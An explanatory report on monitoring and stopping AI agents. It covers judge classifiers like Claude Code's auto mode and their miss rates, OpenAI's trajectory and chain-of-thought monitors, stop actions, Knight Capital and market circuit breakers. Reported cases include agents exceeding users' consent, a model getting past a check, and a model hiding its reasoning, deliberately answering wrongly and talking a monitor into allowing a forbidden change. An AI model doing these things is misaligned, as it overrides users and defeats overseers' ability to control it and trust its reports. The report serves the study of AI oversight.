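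Ray explains that the available information limits how well any rule can trade off missed harms against needless stops. To get past that limit, the company would need more information, for example by asking the supplier whether the first order arrived. Ray also warns that blocking an action can change what an agent does next, so error rates from runs without a monitor may be wrong once the monitor starts intervening.

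The calculation becomes less reliable when harm is rare and severe. If a fraudulent payment could cost €5 million and a needless stop still costs €10, the threshold is about 1 in 500,000. To be 95% confident that the risk is below that, the company would need about 1.5 million payments in a row without fraud. If the estimated loss is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the threshold could be from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 million.

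A learned model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the records include 30 visits to a state with three possible next states, and none of the visits led to fraud. Adding one to each count gives an estimated fraud probability of 1 in 33, far above the threshold. Without that adjustment, the estimate is zero. Whether the monitor stops the agent depends on the adjustment rather than on evidence about fraud.

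Average costs are also a poor guide when a single loss could bankrupt a company, because it couldn't make up that loss later. For severe harms, it makes more sense to limit the possible loss than to estimate a tiny probability. The invented company could require a person to approve any payment above €20,000 and set a daily limit on what agents can pay in total. It can enforce both without knowing how likely fraud is.

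### Fixed limits or learned ones

The main argument for fixed limits is that they can rule out an action altogether, whereas a learned detector or a better-trained agent only makes it less likely. Hong and colleagues found that agents broke enforceable requirements in 20 to 78% of tasks when the requirements appeared only in the prompt. Fixed checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because they could work out from a refusal what to correct.

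Two papers on systems that enforce rules about the order of actions report similar results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) claims that agents followed the rules in every run. *Soteria* (2026) reports no violations in 207 tasks across three benchmarks, with an average success rate 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. The success rate is more informative than the absence of violations, because a program that refuses every action that breaks a written rule should produce no violations of that rule.

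However, the rule itself may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses fixed rules, warns that a missing exception or an incomplete fact can lead to a wrong decision even when the program applies the rule consistently. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that enforcement cannot restore a condition that whoever wrote the rule forgot. If a fraudster's account gets into the invented company's supplier register, the payment rule will allow every transfer to that account. A learned limit might detect the unusual payments even though nobody had written a rule about them.

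The company should use fixed limits for harms that it can define and can't tolerate, and add learned limits that can only restrict agents further. A mistake in the learned limits then can't permit anything that the fixed limits forbid, but it can still stop acceptable work. In the driving tests, ProbGuard's middle setting had a false positive rate of 75%. A limit that performed like that on purchases would be more useful for choosing which orders a clerk should review than for stopping agents.

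## Language models as judges of agents' actions

Some limits depend on what a person meant, and neither a fixed rule nor a statistic can measure that. Suppose the office manager at the invented company writes to agent 117, "We're nearly out of toner, please sort it out." The agent proposes to buy a €480 printer that comes with four cartridges. The fixed rules would allow the order because the supplier is on the register and the price is within the €500 limit, but the manager probably wanted toner, not a printer.

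A rule against buying printers would block this order, but it would also block printer orders that somebody had requested. The monitor has to compare the order with the manager's message, which she could have worded in many ways. Answering a question like "did the user authorise this?" therefore requires a judge that can interpret language, which in practice means a second language model.

### How a judge is built

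The judge receives some evidence, a set of rules and a question. For the printer, its input might look like this:

```
rules       block purchases that nobody asked for
            exception: parts needed to use the item requested
request     "We're nearly out of toner, please sort it out."
action      place_order: 1 printer with 4 cartridges, €480
question    Did the user authorise this action? Answer yes or no.
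```

An ordinary program then reads the answer and either forwards the order or refuses it.

The designers have to choose carefully what evidence the judge receives. If it also received agent 117's explanation that the printer costs less per page than new cartridges, it might let the order through. Without the manager's request, it would have nothing to compare the order with.

### The steps in Anthropic's auto mode

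The best-documented judge of this kind is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and after many requests they stop paying close attention. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, passes most of these decisions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

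Anthropic mainly wanted to stop overeager actions, in which an agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve of. In one incident at the company, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else.

Auto mode allows some actions without review, including reading and searching files, which change nothing, and editing files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Users can also exempt particular commands. But auto mode suspends very broad exemptions, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

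The remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a fast filter, a model that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the same model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Since only the final instruction differs, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

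The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data or switching off logs, and a short list of exceptions. They tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Users can add their own rules and list the services they trust.

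After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Repeated refusals bring in a person. A false alarm therefore usually adds one attempt and doesn't end the session.

Work that passes between agents needs extra checks, because a judge that watches only the second agent could mistake the first agent's request for an order from the user. Auto mode avoids this by running the classifier when one agent delegates a task to another, while the original user's messages are still available. It runs the classifier again when the second agent finishes, because that agent may have read malicious instructions while working. The first check can block the delegation, while the second only attaches a warning to the results.

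### Hiding the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return. Anthropic hides the agent's messages because an agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It hides the tool results because a web page or file might contain instructions aimed at the classifier. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

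Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs, using a set of real overeager actions as the test. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse, possibly because the transcript became longer and the agent's description of events influenced the decision. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

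The chosen design also makes it harder to detect details the agent invented. If the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to get better protection against planted instructions.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

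| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release actions but never block new ones. Adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Based on the figures, it released about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage had caught.

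That trade may be worthwhile for routine work. An agent that takes 5,000 acceptable actions a day would have about 425 of them refused with the first stage alone and about 20 with both stages. For payments, where a missed error does far more harm than a delay, the invented company might prefer to have a person review everything the first stage flags.

The 17% corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions, too few for a precise estimate. It may also be too low, for two reasons. The set includes only actions that somebody noticed, and those that nobody noticed might be harder for a classifier too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should receive, and a system usually does somewhat better on the cases its developers used to adjust it.

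### Misreading the scope of consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission to take that particular action. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The request was related to this action but did not cover overwriting other people's work. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval of a new one.

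A judge could make the same mistake at the invented company. The manager approves a €450 order from a supplier the company has never used, and the next day the agent orders €450 of goods from another new supplier. The judge might treat the first approval as general permission to try new suppliers. To avoid this, it would have to check exactly what the manager approved, for how much money, and whether the approval covered one order or all similar ones. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

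Users can help by saying what they do and don't authorise. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on the agents themselves, with 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, but did so in 17.1% of them without that statement. (This figure counts agents' actions and is unrelated to the classifier's 17%, which counts a judge's errors.) Removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model that the researchers compared across products. An instruction such as "Order four toner cartridges and nothing else" would probably make agent 117 less likely to propose a printer, and would make the judge's question easier if it still did.

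### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate for auto mode, which was tested in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. The 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. One asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also contained similarly named jobs the user had not authorised the agent to touch.

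For each prompt, the researchers fixed in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. The agents attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a language model labeled each by comparing it with that list. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
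| File edits, not reviewed | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. File edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%. Auto mode allows edits in the project folder without review, and in the test environment, lists of jobs and stored files were kept as files in that folder, so editing one could have the same effect as running a command. Among the actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

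The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected mistakes from its employees' ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. They stress that the two rates aren't directly comparable and that theirs shouldn't be used to predict performance in normal use. One kind of task, deleting stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the overall miss rate would have been 64%.

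The classifier also lacked information it needed for this test. If a job's name doesn't reveal its owner, nobody can tell from the command's text whether the job belongs to the user. The agent may have looked up the owner, but auto mode hides the result from the classifier. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on how sweeping a command looked. It missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it was broadest, although the mix of tasks explains some of that difference. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned of such misses when a user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier knows too little about the user's systems.

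Agents still completed slightly more of the tasks safely with auto mode (32.8%) than without any permission checks (29.7%). Most of the gain came from the classifier stopping unauthorised service restarts. The experiment used one model and ran each prompt once, so a gain of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Its input now shows whether the agent is about to upload code to a public or private destination, and what unsaved work a command could discard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the improved version by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks had led to the improvements, but on a separate set that Anthropic never received, the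 new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

These facts come from the system, not from the agent's account of it, so they don't give the agent a new way to persuade the judge. The invented company could likewise look up who is responsible for the budget for each order and what that person has approved, and add this to the judge's input.

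### Classifier and people compared

A judge with a 17% miss rate is a big improvement over no check, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse than having a person carefully review every action. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how carefully people review actions.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands.

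The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and a human reviewer both had to approve every command, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A tired reviewer therefore adds little, since people caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

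People also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Perhaps people review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make, though plans may also contain more to object to.

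Several features of the study favour the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's mistakes are typically about consent. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. Its earlier false positive rate of 0.4% suggests that it didn't block everything, but that figure comes from a different set of actions.

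Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscriptions, and it advertised in the same article that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Independent replication would be valuable. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't reverse it, at least for obvious dangers and people who approve dozens of requests in a row. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

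The article also reports that Anthropic had a language model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without permission checks, so nearly all the resistance came from the agents rather than the judge.

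### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

A judge can assess every action correctly and still miss harm that comes from the sequence, as when an agent reads a sealed bid and then emails a competitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a failure during testing of an internal model that could work on a problem without supervision for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it got past a check designed to judge individual actions. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops, to assess what the sequence of actions is leading to rather than whether each action is allowed.

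If the trajectory suggests that the agent is evading a user's instruction or a safety restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This still relies on human attention, but it should interrupt the user much less often than asking for approval before every command, and the user can examine the whole sequence of actions.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the new safeguards. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that the actions they missed were all of low severity. The model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because its choices are partly random and OpenAI could not recreate the situations perfectly.

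The article doesn't report the number of situations, the miss rate, the false positive rate or the detection delay, so readers can't compare this monitor with Anthropic's classifier. All the situations also came from failures that OpenAI had already discovered. The "low severity" rating is open to question too, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the agent had permission to stop. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but someone grading the attempt rather than its outcome might have rated it more serious.

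After restoring limited access, OpenAI observed no serious evasion for several weeks. But it had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, so the training may explain the improvement as much as the monitor does. OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

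Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may learn why an agent did something. If agent 88 recommends an expensive supplier, its reasoning might show whether it overlooked a cheaper one or favoured this one on purpose, which its actions alone might not reveal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. In some tests, researchers added a hint to a question, and the monitor had to determine whether the hint had influenced the model's answer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than those that read only actions.

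This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when it received more of the agent's text, but the two companies' monitors had different tasks. Anthropic's classifier judges whether a user authorised an action, and the agent's opinion about that is poor evidence. OpenAI's monitors often had to work out why a model had done something, which its actions may not reveal. Anthropic also added tool results along with the agent's messages, so its test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Anthropic regards judging actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because a harmful action can follow innocent-looking reasoning, and reasoning can reveal harmful intent that the action doesn't show.

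Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor only as long as the model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Monitors that read reasoning did worse on Astra, as did monitors that read everything, while monitors that read only actions did better. Part of this improvement is less encouraging because, in one test, Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden action.

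Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes none at all. When it wrote at length, monitors did about as well as before in several tests, but not all. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems with an estimated length of 31 minutes about half the time. The equivalent length for Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

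Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models a question and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so a monitor reading that text would have learned nothing about how the model reached its answer.

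In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When researchers mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also read the actions still caught them all.

OpenAI emphasises that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. A separate test of behaviour also supports OpenAI's claim. Sol tried to get around another model's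 refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

Reading a model's actions and reasoning may not be enough to catch some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also reads actions, caught almost none from either model, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake. OpenAI is therefore looking into other methods, including monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

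The invented company could still use its agents' reasoning, but only as evidence against an action. If agent 88 writes that it is choosing a supplier to avoid a spending check, the monitor should pause it. If the reasoning looks innocent or is missing, the judge should decide as though it had never received any. This would also limit the danger that an agent's own account gets a bad action approved, which led Anthropic to hide the agent's messages. In one of OpenAI's staged sabotage tests, Astra's description of a forbidden change was enough to get the change past a monitor that read everything.

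## How agents are stopped and restarted

When a monitor finds a problem, it has to choose how much to stop. If agent 117 at the invented company orders the same toner twice, the monitor can refuse the second order. Shutting down all 200 agents would also prevent the duplicate, but it would delay about 21,000 other actions every half hour.

### Six stop actions

The table lists stop actions from the narrowest to the broadest.

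| Stop action | Possible trigger | Speed | What it can leave half done | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | A payment to an account outside the supplier register | Before the action happens | A task with one step missing | The agent finds another way, or a person approves the call |
| Pause a session | The same order three times in a row | At the agent's next step | An order already sent but not confirmed | Resume from the saved state |
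| Withdraw credentials | An agent opens the payroll records | At once, or when the credential expires | Work in every system that used the same login | Issue new credentials, with fewer permissions if possible |
| Isolate an agent | An agent passes on planted instructions | Within seconds | Requests from other agents that get no answer | Check the agent's memory, then reconnect it |
| Halt a group | A false bankruptcy report spreads among 12 agents | As fast as the slowest agent stops | Shared tasks and locked files | Correct the error everywhere, then restart one agent at a time |
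| Halt the fleet | Total spending passes its limit, or the monitor stops receiving records | As fast as the shared gateway closes | Everything in progress | Restart in stages |

Of these methods, only refusing a call always acts before the harm. The others prevent the next action, so their speed matters more. The invented company's fleet carries out about 700 actions a minute, so a halt that takes a minute to reach every agent lets that many through.

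Withdrawing an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. If the supplier's website checks each login against a central list, removing agent 117 from the list works at once. But many systems issue a pass that stays valid for a fixed time, and they don't check the list again until the pass expires. If passes last an hour, the agent could carry out about 200 more actions after being removed from the list. Shorter passes reduce this delay, but the agent has to renew them more often.

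Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the work it has already scheduled or delegated. If agent 117 scheduled an order for midnight and the company's server runs the schedule, the order will still go out. A payment agent that has accepted a request from agent 117 will also continue processing it. The monitor therefore needs records of scheduled and delegated work to decide what else it must stop.

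It usually makes sense to start with the narrowest action that contains the problem and widen it if the problem continues. But if the damage is fast and expensive and its cause is unknown, the company should stop everything that might be involved and then look for the cause.

Most companies have cruder tools than the table suggests. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, 2026) describes the usual methods as borrowed from ordinary computing: ending a process, revoking a key, suspending an account or blocking a network connection. They work, but ending a process saves none of the agent's progress, leaves no record of what happened, and can't stop one kind of action while allowing the rest. Some software for building agents can pause and resume a task, but often only through its own code, so a separate monitor has no standard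 way to trigger the pause.

### Safe states and half-finished payments

A safe state is one in which an agent can stay stopped without making things worse. For a purchasing agent, that depends on where in a task it stops. Suppose an agent is paying a €300 invoice:

```
1. reserve €300 in the fleet's budget
2. send the payment instruction to the bank
3. receive the bank's confirmation
4. mark the invoice as paid
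```

If the monitor stops the agent after step 1, no money has moved and the state is safe. Somebody should still release the reservation, or the fleet will have €300 less to spend than it should.

Between steps 2 and 3, nobody at the company knows whether the bank has paid. If the agent restarts and sends the instruction again, the supplier may receive €600, but if the agent assumes that the payment went through, the supplier may receive nothing. After step 3, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, so another agent might pay it again.

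The simplest solution is to let a payment finish once it has started. The monitor would mark the session for a pause, which would take effect before step 2 or after step 4. This delays the pause by a few seconds if the bank answers promptly. If it doesn't, the company needs a time limit after which the agent stops anyway and a person takes over the payment.

The company can also make an interruption less harmful. The payment software can record each action before taking it, so that a person can find every payment that might be incomplete. It can also give each payment a unique reference number, which many payment services use to recognise and ignore repeated instructions. With both measures, the agent can restart between steps 2 and 3, ask the bank about that reference number, and use the answer to decide how to continue.

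The agent should not finish a payment if the payment itself is the problem. If the monitor finds just after step 2 that the invoice is fraudulent, it should stop the agent immediately, and somebody should ask the bank to cancel or recall the money. Unlike undoing a database change, a recall is a new action that may fail. A stop condition for payments should therefore specify whether the agent may complete the current payment.

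A paused task can also become unsafe over time. An agent paused on Friday may resume on Monday with outdated prices or an approval the manager has since withdrawn, so it should check both again before it orders anything.

### Refuse and continue

False alarms are a good reason to prefer narrow stops. Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks its coding agent's actions, wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. For a session of 200 actions, if the errors are independent:

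```
chance of no wrongful block  = 0.996^200 = 0.45
chance of at least one       = 1 − 0.45  = 0.55
```

If every block ended the session, 55% of these sessions would end needlessly. Halting the whole fleet after any flagged action would be worse, because the hypothetical company's million actions a day would produce about 4,000 false flags, each of which would be enough to stop every agent.

When auto mode refuses an action, it lets the agent continue but instructs it not to work around the block. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the software ends the process. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want.

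If errors were independent, only about one harmless 200-action session in 80,000 would contain three wrongful refusals in a row. The true rate is probably higher, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first. If each retry had a 50% chance of another wrongful refusal, nearly one session in five would reach the three-refusal limit. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative after one refusal, which suggests that the true rate is well below one in five.

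The limit of 20 refusals suits a coding session better than an agent that runs all day. A purchasing agent that is wrongly refused about 20 times a day would be stopped about once a day. The invented company could instead count refusals over the last 1,000 actions, where about four would be normal.

An agent can also retry a harmful action after each refusal. The classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If it judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried something harmful three times would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, and 20 attempts would raise that to 98%. These figures are probably too high, because a classifier will often give the same answer to nearly the same request. Even so, the company might allow 20 refused price searches but only one refused payment.

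### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial markets used automatic stops before any AI company did, and one of their most expensive failures came from a program that had no such stop. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. Knight was updating the program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to update one of eight servers, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally had a stop condition, a counter that ended the buying or selling when an order was complete. Knight moved the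 counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the function. When the update accidentally switched the function on, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled, producing 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight had received warnings. Starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. (An alert also failed to stop one of OpenAI's runs in 2026.)

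Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

Senior staff noticed the growing position when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could only display it. The tool raised no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so a person had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the system that failed here.

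The staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight violated the market access rule that the SEC had adopted in 2010, which required brokers to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls, but mainly by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

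Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that the order showed brokers what the rule covered, since the SEC hadn't issued formal guidance. The law firm also connected the case to Regulation SCI, which the SEC had proposed in March 2013 to set requirements for exchanges' systems and other important market systems.

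### Market-wide halts

Stock exchanges can also stop all trading at once. US exchanges introduced these halts, called circuit breakers, after shares fell by 22.6% on one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls by 7%, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts can each occur only once a day, and neither can be triggered from 3:25 p.m. onward.

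The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread:

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.83% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds halted on time, and that every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator formed the group, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

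Trading in connected markets continued briefly after each halt began. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index received no automatic signal. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and the trades stood. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

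The group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices did become less volatile after trading resumed, but nobody knows what would have happened without a halt, and the exchanges were evaluating their own mechanism. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, found no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

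China fared much worse with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which had a stricter limit of 5%. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four trading days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly withdrew it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

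### The magnet effect

One explanation for China's failure is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an approaching halt and so bring it closer. Suppose a shareholder plans to sell in the afternoon to pay a bill. If the market is down 4% and trading will stop at 5%, she has a reason to sell now. Her sale lowers the price a little more, which gives the next shareholder a stronger reason to sell. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed a theory of this kind, in which halts lead traders to trade earlier.

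*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt is risky because investors can't react to news during it. As a halt becomes more likely, fewer investors want to hold shares, and the price has to fall until somebody is willing to buy. Prices then become more volatile near the limit that triggers the halt, and the chance of reaching it rises faster and faster.

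The researchers compared the model with trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a limit, volatility and trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but bad news could produce much the same pattern by both pushing prices towards the limit and making traders nervous.

Other evidence is mixed:

- In October 1997, US trading halted after a fall of about 4.5%. When it resumed, prices took only 24 minutes to reach a second limit, which closed the market for the day. Many people thought that the two limits were too close together and had added to the selling.
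- *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few stocks approaching their own upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a general halt.
- Two studies of Chinese stocks point in opposite directions. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports a magnet effect, while *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that traders slow down near the limit.
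- WFE, the exchanges' international industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the US halts in March 2020.

The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, reasoning that prices kept falling after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either limit. This is weak evidence about whether there was a rush before the halts, especially since three of the four came within six minutes of the opening. The exchange group's data are more relevant because they cover the moments before the halts, but they come from only four events.

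The magnet effect therefore seems plausible, and it probably depends on how the limit is set. Chen recommends setting the limit in proportion to normal volatility, since prices in a volatile market like China's will often be near a tight limit. He also advises looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. In another model, from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by high volatility caused less of a rush to trade than one triggered by a price level.

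### Which lessons carry over to agents

Knight's failure is the closer parallel, because a purchasing agent that keeps ordering toner has the same fault as a program that keeps buying shares. At the invented company, each important limit should trigger an automatic action at the last point before an order leaves the company. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming requests would have caught both faults. The company should also decide in advance when staff must disconnect a system they don't yet understand.

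As with the futures market's one-minute delay, parts of a fleet may stop at different times. If a fleet halt closes the order gateway automatically but somebody has to phone the freight company to stop deliveries, deliveries will stop later than orders. Rehearsals can reveal such mismatches. While preparing for a test in 2019, US exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They now test their halts four times a year, and the MWCB Working Group wants important trading firms to take part at least once a year.

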